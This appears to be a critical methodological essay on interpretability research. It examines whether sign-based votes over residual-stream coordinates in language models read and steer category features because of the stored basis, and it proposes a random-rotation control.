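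The same calculation applies to a category direction. In a random basis with 2,560 coordinates, a vector that keeps only the signs of the direction's 200 largest entries, with zeros elsewhere, would still have a cosine of about 0.6 with the direction. A random vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A vote over 200 well-chosen coordinates therefore roughly measures how far a state lies along the category direction, even if the direction has no special relation to the axes.

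Nalagatla also replaced every value in the final state with its sign (+1 or −1) and multiplied the result by the unembedding matrix. The model's original first choice was still among the top five tokens in about 60% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. Randomly permuting the signs reduced this to zero. This control doesn't test whether the choice of basis matters, because permuting the signs destroys the state, whereas rotating the model preserves it. The cosine of 0.80 suggests that signs would also predict tokens well in a random basis, and they might even do better there, because outlier dimensions lower the cosine in the stored basis.

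Nalagatla and colleagues later separated signs from sizes inside the model. They corrupted the part of a prompt that names its subject, then restored the original signs at that position while keeping the corrupted sizes. At a single early layer, this recovered a median of 94% to 100% of the lost probability of the right answer. Using random signs instead made the right answer less likely than before.

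Signs should have a geometric advantage here too. In a random basis, combining the original signs with the corrupted sizes would give a vector with a cosine of about 0.64 to the original state, even if the original and corrupted sizes were unrelated, while combining the original sizes with random signs would give a cosine near zero. The later layers might also respond specially to signs, but this experiment can't distinguish that from the geometric advantage.

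### What the controls rule out

The June 2026 text has two main controls for reading categories. In the first, Nalagatla replaced the 50 examples with random tokens. The best of several thousand coordinates will separate any 50 tokens slightly by luck. In this control, 99% of the random sets scored below a threshold that ranged from 0.64 to 0.69, depending on the model. The real categories scored well above it.

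In the second control, he ran the method on models with random weights. The best single coordinate averaged 0.60 to 0.68. No category reached 0.75 in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma, but 11 did in Mistral. Training therefore creates the information that the vote reads. But a rotated copy of a trained model has the same information, so this control provides no evidence about the axes.

Both the June text and the later version lack a rotation control, a test that randomly rotates the trained model's states and repeats the whole procedure. Nalagatla and colleagues instead cite the 2023 experiments by Elhage and colleagues as evidence that the stream lines up with its axes. Those experiments found a few coordinates with extreme sizes, but the sign method discards size.

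Some of their other experiments come close to a rotation control and suggest that the vote works without special axes. One uses the small networks that Elhage and colleagues built to demonstrate superposition. The architecture doesn't favour any basis, because nothing in these networks acts separately on the hidden coordinates. One network represented 41 features in 20 dimensions, so at least 21 of them had no axis of their own. Counting signs detected all 41, as did measuring each feature along its own direction.

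The attention values provide another comparison, because the matrix *V* can mix all the coordinates of the stream. If the categories depended on the stored axes, this mixing could easily destroy them. The best single value coordinate averaged 0.883 in Gemma, compared with 0.877 in the stream at the same layer, and 0.842 in Mistral, compared with 0.854. Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that the projection preserves the alignment with the axes. A simpler explanation is that the stream had little alignment to lose. But *V* is learned, not a random rotation, so training could have given it some special structure.

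They also applied the vote to MLP neurons, which do have a privileged basis. Groups of neurons scored between 0.973 and 0.994, and groups of coordinates between 0.968 and 0.993. The vote therefore barely detects the difference in basis, even though Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many coordinates of MLP outputs as neurons to build equally effective circuits.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

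To argue further for the stored axes, Nalagatla trained a linear probe for each category and compared its weights with the signs from the vote. Among 6,962 coordinates that scored above 0.7, the signs matched 99.9% of the time, though the later version reports 91% to 98%. The probe's average AUC was only 0.018 higher than the vote's. He concludes that the probe had learned to vote along the axes instead of finding a rotated direction.

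In almost any basis, the sign of a linear probe's weight on a coordinate would match whether that coordinate tends to be higher or lower for the category. If the category direction for animals is (2, 0), a probe gives the first coordinate a positive weight. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the direction is (1.41, 1.41), and a probe gives both coordinates positive weights. The signs match in both cases, although the direction lies along an axis only before the rotation.

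Axis alignment would mean that a few coordinates carry most of the weight. The 6,962 coordinates average about 40 per category, and a direction spread evenly over 40 coordinates has a cosine of only 0.16 with each of their axes, so it is not closely aligned with any of them. De Varda and colleagues' comparison of regression weights before and after rotation is a better test of axis alignment, and it did favour the stored basis.

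Nalagatla also trained a nonlinear probe with 128 hidden units, which did no better than the linear one. The linear probe already combines all the coordinates, in whatever proportions work best, so this comparison tests whether nonlinear combinations help. It doesn't support his claim that combining coordinates has no practical benefit. There was also little room for improvement, because the linear probe's AUC was above 0.996. A rotation doesn't change whether a flat boundary can separate two groups of states, so a linear probe can do equally well in every basis.

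Nalagatla measured the mutual information between the signs of pairs of coordinates, or how many bits of information one sign gives about the other. The average was below 0.006 bits out of a possible 1 in every model, and he describes the coordinates as independent channels.

Small dependencies between pairs of coordinates can add up. If the coordinates follow a joint normal distribution with mean 0, a correlation of 0.14 between two of them gives only about 0.006 bits of mutual information. An average of 0.001 bits over all pairs of 2,560 coordinates would be enough to reduce the effective number of dimensions to about 260. The coordinates as a group would then be far from independent, even though almost any two would look unrelated.

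Mutual information could still reveal something special about the stored basis. An identity from He and colleagues implies that a rotation which reduces kurtosis must increase the overlap between coordinates by a matching amount. In a model with large outliers, rotated coordinates may therefore depend on each other more than the stored ones do. That would be a real advantage of the stored axes, but it would mostly reflect the outliers.

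### Flipping the signs of a group

To test whether models use these groups, Nalagatla gave every coordinate in a category's group the opposite of its expected sign while a model was generating text. He kept each coordinate's size the same and measured the average logit of the category's words. As controls, he gave the same coordinates their expected signs, or flipped the signs of an equal number of random coordinates. The table averages his results over five categories: animals, numbers, colours, food and countries.

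| Model | Opposite of the expected signs | Expected signs | Random coordinates flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | −11.5 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| Gemma 3-4B | −21.8 | +1.7 | −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.5 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −5.3 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

The effect is large in most cases. The two exceptions are animals in Mistral (−1.9, compared with −1.2 for random coordinates) and countries in Qwen3-32B, where the logits rose by 1.2.

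He also flipped another category's group after removing the coordinates it shared with the first. This had about the same small effect as flipping random coordinates, so the first group's effect isn't just general damage from changing a large trained group.

Flipping single coordinates or small groups had no effect. The logits started to fall only when Nalagatla flipped more than about 200 to 500 coordinates, and they fell further with larger groups. So even in the strongest case for the stored basis, changing the output takes a group of hundreds of coordinates, and a label on one member would not describe what happens when that member changes.

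One would also expect to need this many coordinates in an arbitrary basis. In a stream with *d* coordinates of similar size, flipping the signs of *k* of them moves the state by 2√(*k*/*d*) times its length. For *d* = 2,560, flipping one coordinate moves the state by 4% of its length, flipping 200 moves it by 56%, and flipping 500 moves it by 88%. Outlier dimensions are an exception because they are so large. Macocco and colleagues greatly changed some models' predictions by removing only a few dozen of them.

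The controls don't match the size of the edit. If 90% of a group already has the expected signs, making all the signs wrong changes 90% of the coordinates, while making them all right changes only 10%. If the values are similar in size, the first edit moves the state three times as far. Nalagatla acknowledges that forcing the expected signs changes little, since most of the important coordinates already have them. He also reports that the group coordinates tend to have large values, so the random coordinates are probably smaller on average. A better control would flip random coordinates until the state had moved equally far.

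A drop in the average logit of a category's words is also incomplete evidence that the model avoids the category, because the same edit may have lowered the logits of other words. Nalagatla and colleagues say they have validated only that the logits are suppressed, not that the model writes fluent text that avoids the concept.

The effect also depends on depth. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, flipping a group had no effect at layer 48 but worked at layer 60, although the groups detected categories almost equally well at both layers. Nalagatla suggests that the layers in between rebuild the original pattern from earlier context. Good detection at a layer therefore doesn't guarantee that changing the group there will affect the output.

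### Adding a concept to the text

Flipping signs can suppress a category's logits, but it doesn't make a model write about that category. To do that, Nalagatla and colleagues used a different set of signs, which they got by adding up the unembedding vectors of the category's words and taking the sign of each entry in the sum. They then changed the attention-block units whose output weights matched these signs, over a range of middle layers.

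In 48 trials per model, covering 12 concepts, the steered text mentioned the concept and stayed as fluent as before in 60% to 77% of cases. For instance, given the prompt "Yesterday I went to the", Gemma continued with a visit to a zoo when steered towards animals and a trip to buy strawberries when steered towards fruit. These experiments changed attention units, not coordinates of the residual stream, so they are only indirect evidence about the coordinates.

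The researchers report that the coordinates that best reveal a concept are almost entirely different from those in the writing target, with rank correlations of 0.01 to 0.11. But they compared the strength of a coordinate's reading, which can't be negative, with the target's polarity. If the polarity keeps its sign, the correlation could be near zero even if the same coordinates were used for both reading and writing. The reading scores of the top writing coordinates, which averaged only 0.55 to 0.61, are better evidence of a difference. A group of coordinates that is good for detecting animals may therefore not be good for steering towards them.

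### Groups chosen for their effect

Selecting units can produce strong results even when the units are random. Nalagatla looked for MLP neurons that write a feature's sign pattern to the stream. In Qwen 3.5-4B, a typical pattern covered about 900 coordinates. He ranked the 9,216 neurons in the preceding block by how well the signs of their output weights matched the pattern, then took a majority vote of the best 200. The vote matched a median of 79% of the pattern. He presents this as evidence that many neurons write the pattern together.

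Random neurons would do even better. By chance, the best 200 of 9,216 random sign patterns would each match about 54% of the 900 signs. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote among them would match about 87%. The real neurons probably do worse because their weights resemble each other. Nalagatla tested random weights for single neurons and found that the trained models produced a few strong matches that random weights never did. But he reports no such control for the groups, and the later version no longer claims that these neurons write the patterns.

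The same caution applies to small groups chosen by their estimated effect on the output. In an exploratory experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a researcher ranked units by their effect on a chosen logit difference, estimated from the gradient much as Arora and colleagues did. Changing the top 100 units shifted that difference by about 11 logits, while changing 100 random units had almost no effect. Changing the top 200 altered the model's top predicted word.

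These units were MLP neurons, recorded after the nonlinearity, so the result doesn't show that small groups of residual stream coordinates can control a model. A gradient-based ranking is designed to find units with a large effect, and would find some in a random basis too. To learn whether one basis is better than another, a researcher would have to apply the same ranking in both and compare the number of units needed for the same effect.

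### What a rotation control would probably find

A rotation control for Nalagatla's method would be easy to run. One could multiply the recorded states by a single random rotation, select new groups, and score them on words not used in the selection. For the sign flips, one could rotate the state at the chosen layer, flip the signs of the new group, and rotate the state back before the model continues.

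The group vote would probably score almost as well after rotation, because it approximates a category direction in any basis. The best single coordinate would probably score slightly lower, since de Varda and colleagues found that stored coordinates match categories a little better than random axes. Flipping a new group of similar size should still lower the category's logits.

The number of coordinates that pass the 0.75 threshold is harder to predict. A coordinate that is positive on exactly half the vocabulary can reach 0.75 only if it has the same sign on every example. The best coordinates therefore tend to be mostly positive or mostly negative across the vocabulary, and a rotation changes which coordinates have such a bias. The control should be run both with the raw signs and after subtracting each coordinate's average. The choice of average also matters. Nalagatla and colleagues found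 that subtracting the average over isolated tokens and subtracting the average over running text gave opposite signs for 48.5% of the coordinates in Gemma.

The method would still be useful if these predictions are right. On a test of toxic language in eight models, a count of signs fitted to labelled examples reached peak AUCs of 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 for trained probes. Nalagatla claims only that the stored basis is sufficient for reading features, not that it is the best or the only one, and the same could be true of almost every basis. If the vote instead became much less accurate after rotation, or needed several times as many coordinates to reach the same accuracy, that would be strong evidence that training had organised these categories along the stored axes.
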